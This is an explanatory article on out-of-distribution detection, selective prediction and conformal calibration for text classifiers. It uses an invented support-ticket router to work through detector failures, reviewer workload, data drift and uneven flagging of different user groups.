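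When the images came from new classes, every image that a perfect OOD detector flagged was an error, because the network had no correct label for it. The median share of errors caught was still below 93%, because the remaining errors were all on familiar images, which a perfect detector accepts by definition. On altered images and adversarial attacks, the detector missed more errors and also flagged many images the network had classified correctly.

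The share of errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose the ticket router misroutes 5% of 10,000 ordinary tickets, or 500. If 10,000 requests that fit none of its teams also arrive, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 such requests arrive, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. A system that rarely receives unfamiliar text therefore gets little protection from even a perfect OOD detector.

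Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, including maximum softmax probability (MSP), energy and Mahalanobis distance. The detectors ranked differently when the task was to catch errors instead of OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training embeddings and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. A developer who picks a detector by its score on an OOD benchmark may therefore not get the one that catches the most errors.

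When Guérin and colleagues left out the training images that the network had misclassified, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and its flags were about as precise as before. Misclassified images often lie far from the rest of their class and stretch the boxes. The four cases also apply to text, but the percentages may not, because these experiments all used images.

### What confidence and distance measure

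Real detectors have to infer an input's source from what a classifier computes. Li and colleagues argue that confidence reflects doubt between the known labels and distance reflects unusual embeddings, and that neither directly shows where an input came from. They trained a small network on photos of cars and trucks, then showed it dogs. It took dogs for trucks, with confidence in the same range as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

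The opposite mistake occurs with ImageNet photos that contain more than one kind of object, because networks tend to have low confidence in any single label for them. When Li and colleagues tested how well output-based scores distinguished these photos from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%.

Distance scores can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' embeddings lay almost entirely among the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

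A better distance formula cannot help if the embeddings don't capture the difference between ID and OOD inputs. To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both ID and OOD images. They call it an oracle because a normal detector has no OOD examples to learn from. The oracle still made mistakes on new classes that resemble ImageNet's. Even with embeddings from DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 95%.

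Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe this remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same embeddings, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. They themselves call the oracle a proxy for the best possible detector.

In another experiment, they used the OOD images to choose which directions in the embeddings Mahalanobis distance should consider. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, so the embeddings already contained much of the useful information, but irrelevant directions had obscured it. However, the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what inputs will arrive can't know which directions to keep. Developers of text classifiers face a similar choice. Chen and colleagues found that RoBERTa's original embeddings were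 better for detecting new styles and its fine-tuned embeddings were better for detecting new topics.

### Why common remedies fall short

Outlier exposure tries to teach the classifier what unfamiliar inputs look like. The developer collects sample outliers and trains the classifier to split its probability evenly between the classes whenever it receives one. The training objective adds a second term to the usual one:

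L = average loss on ID examples + α × average loss on outliers

The constant α sets how much the outliers count. For an outlier, the loss is the average of −log pₖ over all K classes, which is lowest when every class has probability 1/K. The ticket router gave the vaccination question probabilities of 87.5%, 7.2% and 5.3%, so its loss would be 1.90. An even split would lower it to 1.10.

Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photos, using other photographs as outliers. The network got better at detecting most collections of new classes but not handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the outliers. It also became less accurate at its own task. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on photos that showed familiar classes but came from other collections or had noise, blur or fog added. The training had taught the network to assign low confidence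 to unfamiliar images, including many that it could otherwise have classified correctly.

An extra class for outliers has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

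Another approach is to train several networks and flag the inputs on which they disagree. Their disagreement reflects uncertainty about what to conclude from the training data, and it shrinks as the training data grow. Unfamiliar inputs will still arrive after a developer collects more familiar ones, so disagreement cannot directly measure unfamiliarity. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a related method got worse at detecting OOD images as the training data increased.

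Likelihood scores don't use labels, but they leave out how probable an input is among OOD inputs, which a likelihood ratio includes. A better model of familiar inputs can therefore be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar inputs are numbers drawn from normal distributions with a variance of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A model centred on 0 describes the familiar numbers perfectly, but it gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although −2 is far more likely to be a familiar number. Its AUROC is 85.5%. A model centred far below 0 describes the familiar numbers very badly, but it gives lower numbers a higher likelihood, which is the best possible ranking, and its AUROC is 92.1%.

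### Li and colleagues' test on text

Most of this evidence comes from images, but Li and colleagues also tested BART, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on MNLI's sentence pairs. The two OOD datasets were SNLI, whose pairs come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of MNLI pairs, MSP and three other output-based scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of SNLI pairs. Random scores would accept 95%, so BART's confidence did not help identify SNLI pairs. For QNLI, the acceptance rates in the detailed results range from 82.6% to 88.4%, although the paper's main text reports rates above 92%.

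The SNLI result shows that confidence does not reveal a text's source, but it does not show that BART gave wrong answers. SNLI has the same task and labels as MNLI, and Arora and colleagues' RoBERTa, also trained on MNLI, classified about 80.4% of SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 84.8% on MNLI. If BART did about as well on SNLI, it correctly classified roughly four in five of the pairs the detector missed, and flagging those would have wasted reviewers' time. The other fifth would be errors, and FPR95 does not show whether BART was less confident about them. Li and colleagues do not report BART's accuracy on SNLI, so we cannot tell how many of the misses were harmful.

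QNLI is better evidence for their argument because its task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and MNLI's labels do not fit that task well. But Arora and colleagues exclude this kind of task change as unrealistic.

### Ranking answers by the risk of error

Selective prediction aims directly at errors. The system ranks inputs by how likely its answer is to be right and answers only those above a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

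- coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers;
- risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

In symbols, with a score s(x), a threshold λ, the classifier's answer ŷ and the correct answer y:

coverage = P(s(x) ≥ λ)

risk = P(ŷ ≠ y | s(x) ≥ λ)

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often trace selective prediction to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a system should reject an input, given the costs of errors and rejections. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports that many scores for selective prediction come from OOD detection, and that researchers have paid too little attention to how well selective prediction works when the inputs change.

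For example, suppose the ticket router was trained on written tickets, and the online shop also starts sending it transcripts of phone calls. The calls concern the same three teams, so every ticket has a right answer. The table ranks ten invented tickets by MSP. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the router answers that ticket and every ticket above it.

| Ticket | MSP | Router's answer | Coverage | Risk |
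|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| Phone call | 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| Written | 0.97 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| Phone call | 0.95 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| Written | 0.93 | Right | 50% | 0% |
| Phone call | 0.90 | Wrong | 60% | 16.7% |
| Written | 0.85 | Right | 70% | 14.3% |
| Written | 0.74 | Wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| Phone call | 0.66 | Right | 90% | 22.2% |
| Written | 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

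The last two columns give the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, calculated here as the average of the ten risks, is 10.8%, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would put the seven right answers first and have an area of 6.5%. If the shop requires at least 80% of the answers to be right, the router can answer seven tickets, or eight with the perfect ranking.

A perfect OOD detector would accept the six written tickets and flag the four calls. Two of the six answers would be wrong, a risk of 33.3%, higher than if the router had answered everything. Answering the six most confident tickets also gives 60% coverage but halves the risk to 16.7%. MSP does poorly as an OOD detector on these tickets because it is just as high for phone calls as for written tickets.

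### Question answering on unfamiliar sources

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, compared the two aims directly on text. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to answer each question by picking out a phrase from the passage. This amounts to classification with every possible phrase as a class. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which drew on news stories, trivia websites and other sources.

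BERT answered about 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly. On the other datasets, its accuracy ranged from 18.0% on SearchQA to 48.4% on TriviaQA, so abstaining on all unfamiliar questions would have thrown away many correct answers.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. Its inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, always tested it on a third dataset, and averaged the results over all 20 combinations.

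They also trained an outlier detector with the same kind of model, inputs and training questions. The only difference was that it learned to predict whether a question came from SQuAD instead of whether BERT's answer was right. The table shows the share of questions each method could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of the answers correct.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
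|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD and another source | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training a model to predict errors instead of sources raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 18 percentage points. The outlier detector did worse than even maximum softmax probability (MSP), which needs no extra training.

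The OOD detector does worse partly because it misidentifies the source of some questions. A perfect detector would answer every SQuAD question and no others, giving 50% coverage at about 81% accuracy. That is slightly better than MSP but worse than either calibrator. It would still answer the SQuAD questions that BERT gets wrong, so it could not reach 90% accuracy without a second score to identify them.

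Information about a question's source still helps a model predict errors. When BERT's top probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time for SQuAD questions but only 45% for unfamiliar ones, so the same confidence should count for less on an unfamiliar question. The calibrator partly makes this adjustment, perhaps by using passage length, which varies between sources. Removing passage length lowered its coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%.

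Accuracy also differed widely between sources. When 80% of all the answers that the calibrator let through were right, 89.1% of those to SQuAD questions were right, compared with only 59.6% of those to unfamiliar questions. For a user who asked only unfamiliar questions, about two in five of the answers they received would be wrong. A developer who needs the same accuracy for every group of users would need a stricter threshold for unfamiliar questions and some way of recognising them.

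The calibrator works best when its extra training questions resemble the ones it will be used on. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets from web pages, and training on either one helped with the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. BERT is an old model, and some of its answers counted as errors were acceptable but differed from the official ones.

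### When nearly every unfamiliar answer is wrong

Selective prediction needs enough correct answers to choose from. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that had to mark names in financial text. A sentence counted as wrong if the model made any mistake in it.

On familiar text, 34.3% of sentences contained a mistake. When the system answered only the 40% of sentences whose answers were rated most reliable, that share fell below 2%. On moderately unfamiliar text, it fell from 58.8% to between about 15% and 25%, but only when the system answered a small share of the sentences. On the most unfamiliar text, about 95% of sentences contained a mistake, and no score picked out a usefully large set of correct ones. A model with three times as many parameters still made mistakes in 86% of those sentences. The paper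 concludes that abstaining cannot replace training on suitable data.

In that last setting, about 95% of a perfect OOD detector's flags would catch a mistake. In general, this share equals the classifier's error rate on the unfamiliar text. The examples in this section cover almost the whole range of possible error rates.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Flags that would catch an error |
|---|---|---|
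| SST-2 excerpts | Yelp reviews | 5.6% |
| SQuAD questions | TriviaQA questions | 51.6% |
| SQuAD questions | SearchQA questions | 82.0% |
| Financial text | Most unfamiliar text in the 2026 study | about 95% |
| Any set of classes | Text from a new class | 100% |

The text a system receives can also keep changing. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) considers a language model that chooses between given options while its inputs go through a series of shifts. A batch of labelled examples may arrive after each shift. The stated aim is to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the risk of error below a fixed limit, so the system may answer unfamiliar text as long as enough of its answers are right.

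### Better at finding unfamiliar images, worse at finding errors

Distance scores beat MSP in most of Baran and colleagues' OOD tests on text, but those tests do not show which score would catch more classifier errors. On medical images, MSP beats distance scores.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks to diagnose skin and breast conditions from images without rulers or written annotations. Their OOD images were skin photos with rulers and breast ultrasound scans with annotations. These additions do not change the diagnosis, so they are background shifts. The table gives the AUROC of two scores for separating familiar from OOD images and for separating right from wrong diagnoses.

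| Images and network | MSP, OOD images | Mahalanobis, OOD images | MSP, errors | Mahalanobis, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 49.3% | 76.9% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 55.8% | 77.1% | 66.3% | 52.7% |
| Breast, VGG16 | 52.4% | 72.5% | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding OOD images but worse at finding errors in all four tests. On the breast scans, it was barely better than chance at finding errors. Anthony and Kamnitsas also found that filtering by Mahalanobis distance could leave diagnoses that were less accurate than the full set.

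They computed the distance from an early layer of the network, where rulers are easiest to detect. That layer may be a poor place to look for diagnostic errors, but they report the same pattern for other layers. The test sets were small, with about 55 familiar breast scans.

Their study also shows a weakness in judging detectors only by errors. They covered each ruler or annotation with patches from the same image and ran the networks again. Some diagnoses were right only when the ruler or annotation was visible. Images with such diagnoses made up a larger share of the OOD images that MSP accepted than of all the OOD images. These diagnoses count as correct, but they could be wrong at a hospital where rulers and diagnoses are related differently. Text classifiers can also be right for a poor reason, for example by relying on the words two sentences share.

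Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score. When they removed images with a low Mahalanobis score and then those with a low MSP, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer of them depended on the rulers and annotations. However, the system also rejected more images.

### When unfamiliarity is reason enough to abstain

When a text belongs to a class that the classifier does not have, as the vaccination question does, any label the classifier assigns is wrong. For such texts, detecting unfamiliar inputs also means detecting errors, so how well a detector recognises new classes directly measures the errors it prevents.

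A method that predicts errors well on unfamiliar sources can still miss inputs that have no right answer. Kamath and colleagues tested their methods on a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage does not answer. These look like ordinary questions, but any answer is wrong. At deciding which questions were unanswerable, MSP scored 53.1% and the calibrator 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response.

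Where a right answer exists, the case for abstaining depends on the stakes. Arora and colleagues argue that in fields such as healthcare, an error can do enough harm to justify abstaining on unfamiliar text. Suppose a clinic's classifier sorts patients' messages by urgency and is wrong about 0.1% of familiar messages and 5% of unfamiliar ones. If one error is as bad as having to review 200 messages, the clinic should refer any message with more than a 0.5% chance of error for review. It should therefore refer all the unfamiliar messages, even though the classifier would have sorted 19 out of 20 of them correctly.

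The clinic would not normally know the 5% error rate in advance, so it has reason to be cautious with a new source at first. Once reviewers have labelled a few hundred of the flagged messages, the clinic can estimate the error rate and decide whether to keep flagging that source.

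## What flagging costs in daily use

A developer can choose how many familiar messages a detector flags, usually by setting the threshold so that 95% of held-out familiar messages pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The developer can't choose how many OOD messages the detector catches, because that depends on the scores of messages that have not arrived yet.

With the same threshold, a classifier can catch far more of some kinds of OOD input than others. One of Uppaal and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors missed 15.5% of film-review excerpts but 41.0% of RTE sentence pairs. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, note that detectors with this threshold can miss 60% to 96% of OOD inputs on the image benchmark OpenOOD. A catch rate measured on OOD examples collected before release may not hold afterwards,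 because later OOD inputs may be different.

### A day with 10,000 messages

Suppose the ticket router receives 10,000 messages in a day, and 200 of them concern topics that none of its three teams handles. At the usual threshold, the detector wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490. Uppaal and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 46.5% on unseen news topics after fine-tuning. At that rate, the detector misses 93 of the 200 and catches 107. Reviewers then receive 597 messages, only 18% of which concern new topics. Even if the detector caught all 200, only 29% of its flags would be correct, because it would still raise 490 false alarms.

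FPR95 measures a detector's errors at only one threshold. The table's figures for other thresholds are estimates based on the assumption that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar messages follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the detector misses 46.5% of messages on new topics at the usual threshold.

| Familiar messages accepted | False alarms | New topics caught | New topics missed | Flags that are right |
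|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98 | 55 | 145 | 36% |
| 95% | 490 | 107 | 93 | 18% |
| 90% | 980 | 135 | 65 | 12% |
| 80% | 1,960 | 163 | 37 | 8% |
| 53.5% | 4,557 | 190 | 10 | 4% |

Flagging can save money even when few flags are correct. If a review costs 2 euros and a misrouted ticket costs 50, a flag saves money on average when it has more than a 4% chance of preventing an error. Lowering the share of accepted messages from 95% to 90% adds 518 flags, of which 28 (5.4%) are correct, so the shop saves a little money. Lowering it further to 80% adds another 1,008 flags, but the shop loses money on these because only 2.8% are correct.

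The answer also depends on how common new topics are, which the shop may not know. On a day with only 20 messages on new topics, the usual threshold would catch about 11 of them and raise 499 false alarms. The reviews would cost 1,020 euros and prevent about 550 euros of errors.

Most flags can be right even when targets are rare. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) simulated an inbox in which 2% of emails were phishing or spam. Its fine-tuned BERT caught 99.6% of the unwanted emails and raised 83 false alarms per 10,000 emails, so 71% of its flags were right. BERT had trained on examples of phishing and spam, but nobody can train the router's detector on every topic customers might raise.

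At two minutes per message, 597 flags would take 20 hours to review, enough work for two and a half full-time reviewers. Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Bista and colleagues calculated their workload from error rates on public email collections, not by observing analysts. Reviewers who see more than four false alarms for every real case may also start to approve messages without reading them closely, which would make the detector less useful than these figures suggest.

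### Letting reviewers reset the threshold

Vishwakarma and colleagues propose a way to limit misses instead of false alarms. At first, people check every input. As they identify OOD inputs, the system estimates what share of them would pass each possible threshold λ, adds a margin ψ for uncertainty, and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

estimated share of OOD inputs accepted at λ + ψ ≤ α

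where α is the highest acceptable miss rate, such as 5%. The system also sends reviewers a random 20% of the inputs it accepts, since otherwise nobody would notice the OOD inputs that get through. Each OOD input found in this sample counts five times, to stand for those that nobody checked.

The main burden is the initial period of full review. In simulations with a 5% limit, it lasted about 14,200 inputs when 2.5% of them were OOD, and about 1,800 when 20% were. Both figures correspond to roughly 354 OOD inputs. The shop gets 200 OOD messages a day, so collecting 354 would take nearly two days, and reviewers would have to read about 17,700 messages in that time.

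Controlling misses doesn't improve the detection score. With the bell-curve detector in the table, catching 95% of new topics would mean flagging 4,557 familiar messages every day. The estimate also goes out of date when a different kind of OOD input starts to arrive. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore tested a version that uses only recent OOD examples. This version adapts to a change sooner, but having fewer examples keeps the margin ψ wide. A later method, *ASAT* (2025), adjusts the score as well as the threshold, but it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and focuses on semantic shift.

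### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration controls false alarms with a guarantee that holds for any detection score. The developer sets aside n familiar messages that played no part in training or in choosing the score. For each new message x, the system computes

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration messages that score no higher than x) / (n + 1)

and flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With 999 calibration tickets and an α of 5%, it flags a message if at most 49 of the tickets score as low or lower. A new familiar ticket is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing among the lowest 50 is 5%. Ties can only make false alarms rarer.

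This argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration tickets and the new ticket is equally likely. Tickets drawn independently from an unchanging source meet this condition.

With many calibration messages, the threshold is almost the same as the usual one. A developer needs at least 19 messages to use an α of 5%, and at least 99 for 1%, because p(x) can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so with any one set of 999 tickets, the actual false-alarm rate will typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, or nearly 70 messages a day for the shop.

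Calibration matters more when a detector produces only a few distinct scores. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, and it used only 11 values across the collection. A threshold chosen on validation data to produce 1% false alarms produced 4.0%. Conformal calibration reduced false alarms to 0.8%, but the share of unwanted emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Ties probably explain much of the gap, because a threshold flags either all or none of the legitimate emails that share a score.

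GPT-4o's scores took ten distinct values, and with conformal calibration it caught only 56.4% of unwanted emails. Averaging three answers per email, each generated with some randomness, produced 105 distinct scores and raised the catch rate to 73.2%. False alarms rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, still within the 1% target. The finer scores allowed more possible thresholds, but averaging tripled the number of requests to the model.

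### When the traffic changes

If the distribution of familiar messages moves away from the calibration data by a total variation distance of ε, the false-alarm rate can rise to α + ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The shop would not know ε in practice, but suppose a new product changes the wording of 3% of its ordinary tickets. The distance is then at most 3%, so the false-alarm rate could reach 8%, which is 784 false alarms a day instead of 490.

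*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested a much larger change, in which language models were fine-tuned and calibrated on one collection of network traffic and then classified traffic from another. It used another form of conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of classes that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. Two of the models still ranked the right class first in 77% to 78% of cases, but their conformal sets never contained it. The cut-off was matched to the models' confidence on the original traffic, and their confidence in the correct answers on the new traffic fell below it. The method gives no warning of this, although a developer who tracked the sizes of the sets would have noticed such a severe failure.

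Under exchangeability, the values of p(x) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a developer can watch for an uneven spread as a sign that the data has changed. However, *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the values can stay evenly spread even after a drastic change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that changing a language model's inference settings can also break exchangeability, even if users keep sending the same kinds of request.

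*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) lists several conformal methods that tolerate limited departures from exchangeability or adapt as the data change. The simplest remedy is to recalibrate on recent messages, but somebody has to confirm that those messages are familiar. If a developer used only messages the detector had accepted, they would leave out legitimate messages that look odd, and the new threshold would be too strict and flag even more of them.

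### Rejecting requests before a language model answers

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration to reject unsupported requests to services built on large language models. In the paper's example, a shopping assistant receives a request for medical advice. Rejecting it before the model writes anything saves computing time and avoids an unreliable answer.

SCOPE leaves the language model unchanged and uses the embedding of a request's last token at every layer. At each layer, it trains a linear classifier to separate supported requests from a sample of unsupported ones, then keeps the layer whose classifier separates them best. It sets the rejection threshold using only supported requests. With M calibration requests and a target false-rejection rate of 5%, the chance of rejecting a supported request is at most 5% + 1/(M + 1), provided the requests are exchangeable.

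The table gives results for Llama 2 7B.

| Supported text | Supported text rejected | Unsupported text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 4.5% | 100% |
| SST-2 excerpts | 4.0% | 100% |
| CLINC150 banking requests | 8.6% | 100% |
| CLINC150 travel requests | 1.1% | 100% |
| Banking77 requests | 1.4% | 94.5% |

The flag rate for banking requests exceeds the 5% budget, which can happen by chance with a small calibration or test set. These catch rates are very high, but SCOPE has the advantage of training on unsupported requests. A second set of tests drew the boundary between supported and unsupported text in several ways. The table compares SCOPE's linear detector with Mahalanobis distance at the same layer, also with a 5% budget.

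| Supported text | New text | Linear, AUROC | Linear, flagged | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Mahalanobis, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 excerpts | Translation data | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | MNLI sentence pairs | 75% | 40% | 84% | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 98% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| 38 Banking77 intents | The other 39 intents | 45% | 4% | 70% | 18% |
| 38 Banking77 intents | Paraphrases with the intent unchanged | 60% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
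| SST-2 excerpts | More SST-2 excerpts | 50% | 6% | 50% | 5% |

On MNLI pairs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84% but flagged none of them. More than 5% of the newsgroup posts must have scored as more unusual than nearly all the MNLI pairs, so the threshold set to avoid flagging the posts was too high to flag the pairs. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag any out-of-distribution text at the threshold a developer will use.

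The linear detector flagged only 4% of requests from the other 39 Banking77 intents, about the same rate at which it would wrongly flag supported requests. This is hard to reconcile with the 94.5% it caught on Banking77 in the first table. In that experiment, the unsupported training examples may have been more similar to the test requests.

SCOPE also keeps a running tally, starting at 1, of evidence that traffic has changed. With the default settings and a 5% budget, each flag multiplies the tally by 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each acceptance by 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. If the detector flags no more than 5% of messages, the chance that the tally ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a value that high is strong evidence of a change.

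In the shop's traffic, however, the detector flags only 6% of messages, and the tally grows steadily only when that share exceeds about 15%. Replacing 0.30 with a lower number would make the tally respond to smaller increases. Li and colleagues tested it on shuffled streams that each contained one kind of text, so they did not measure how well it works when a few unfamiliar requests arrive among thousands of ordinary ones.

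### Ask, refer or use a larger model

A dialogue system can ask the user what a message means. Den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, use conformal sets to write such questions. If the set contains one intent, the system answers. If it contains two to seven, the system asks the user to choose. If it contains more, the system asks the user to rephrase or brings in a person.

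Suppose that, after calibration, the ticket router's set includes every team with a probability of at least 10%. For "Where is the refund for the jumper I sent back?", the set contains returns (85.8%) and billing (14.2%), so the router prompts the customer to choose between them. For "Which vaccinations do I need for Kenya?", no team is right, so the guarantee that the set includes the right one cannot help. The set contains only delivery (87.5%), and the router sends the question there.

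The same problem appears in den Hengst and colleagues' tests on CLINC150. With ordinary settings, the F1 score for out-of-scope requests was 0.07. Tuning the settings on examples of such requests raised it to 0.91, but the system would then ask more questions, with more options, during normal use.

Users would also face more clarifying questions on real data than on benchmarks. On CLINC150, the system identified a single intent for 97% of supported requests. On Dutch messages from a bank, it rejected 11% as too ambiguous and identified a single intent for only 25% of the rest. About two thirds of all the bank's messages would therefore lead to a question, with an average of 3.46 options. The bank's version aimed for only a 90% guarantee, and it would have asked even more questions with the 99% guarantee used on CLINC150. Den Hengst and colleagues did not measure how customers felt about the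 questions.

Another option is to pass flagged messages to a larger model. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median response time of 2.4 milliseconds for fine-tuned RoBERTa on local hardware and 981 milliseconds for Claude Haiku 4.5. One Haiku request in twenty took longer than 1,787 milliseconds. They compare these times with a limit of about 500 milliseconds for natural conversation, so Haiku's delay matters for a voice assistant but hardly for a support inbox. Haiku cost $0.25 per thousand requests, while RoBERTa had no charge per request.

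At that price, sending Haiku the shop's 597 flagged messages would cost about 15 cents a day, compared with 1,194 euros for human review. If Haiku made errors at the same rates as on CLINC150, it would clear all but 17 of the 490 false alarms and confirm 92 of the 107 messages on new topics. Reviewers would then receive 109 messages instead of 597, and 84% of them would be on new topics. These figures are probably optimistic, because flagged messages are likely to be harder than average.

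Haiku would not process the 93 messages that the first detector missed. Running it on all 10,000 messages would cost $2.50 and catch about 171 of the 200, but it would produce about 344 false alarms. Rodrigues and Vas recommend combining a fast classifier with a language model for uncertain or noisy inputs. Services that already run a language model could add SCOPE's detector with little delay, since it lengthened the model's initial processing from 9.6 to only 9.8 milliseconds.

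### Who gets flagged

In SCOPE's paraphrase test, Mahalanobis distance flagged every paraphrase, even though all of them asked for something the service supported. The result shows that a detector can reject supported requests because of their wording alone, which is worrying for people who write differently from most users. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so the test doesn't show how the detector would treat a regional dialect or a second-language speaker's English.

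Such flags may prevent few errors. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that a language model's likelihood separated Yelp reviews from SST-2 excerpts almost perfectly, although the classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp. If a group of customers writes in an equally distinctive style, a likelihood detector could send most of their messages to reviewers even though the router would have handled them correctly. Those customers would then wait longer for help. Similarly, a forum that hides flagged comments until someone checks them could leave a group with a distinctive style out of the discussion.

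A guarantee on the average rate of false flags doesn't prevent a detector from flagging one group of customers much more often than another. Suppose that 490 of the shop's 9,800 familiar messages come from customers who write in a dialect, and the detector flags 30% of them, or 147. If it also flags 343 of the other 9,310, or 3.7%, the overall rate is exactly 5%, but an ordinary message in the dialect is about eight times as likely to be flagged as any other ordinary message. Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover fairness between subgroups.

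Mentioning a demographic group can also affect how a system treats a message. Studies of this effect usually start with CivilComments, a collection of online comments included in WILDS, a 2021 set of benchmarks for distribution shift. A standard BERT classifier was much less accurate on the group it handled worst than on average, but this gap doesn't measure how often a detector would flag comments about each group.

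*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low, known as selective classification, can widen accuracy gaps between groups even while average accuracy improves. A developer who checks only the average may not notice. Selective classification still worked well with models that were equally accurate across groups before any abstention. The paper does not settle how to weigh the drawbacks of abstaining more often for some groups.

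Newer measurements confirm that abstentions can be uneven, although they concern language models' refusals rather than OOD detectors. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), language models classified voters by race from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 left about 9,700 voters unlabelled, and Gemini 2.5 Flash left about 1,900. Dropping Haiku's unlabelled voters shifted the estimated share of Black voters registered as Democrats by 4.2 percentage points and their estimated average age by 4.4 years. For Gemini, the shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. Discarding unanswered cases can therefore distort estimates about a group, depending on the model.

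*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) tested small language models that had been trained to imitate larger ones. The test questions concerned stereotypes and did not contain enough information for an answer. They were grouped by the people they described, not by who asked them. After learning from Phi-3.5-mini, one small model answered 47.7% of the age questions that a reference model had declined, but only 16.0% of those about socioeconomic status. With Gemma-2-9B as the teacher, the figures were 6.3% and 1.8%.

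A developer could set a separate threshold for each group, so that 5% of ordinary messages from every group go to reviewers. This requires enough calibration messages from each group. It also requires knowing each customer's group, which customers may not want a shop to record. Lowering the threshold for dialect writers would mean that they wait for a reviewer less often, but more of their questions about new topics would reach the wrong team.
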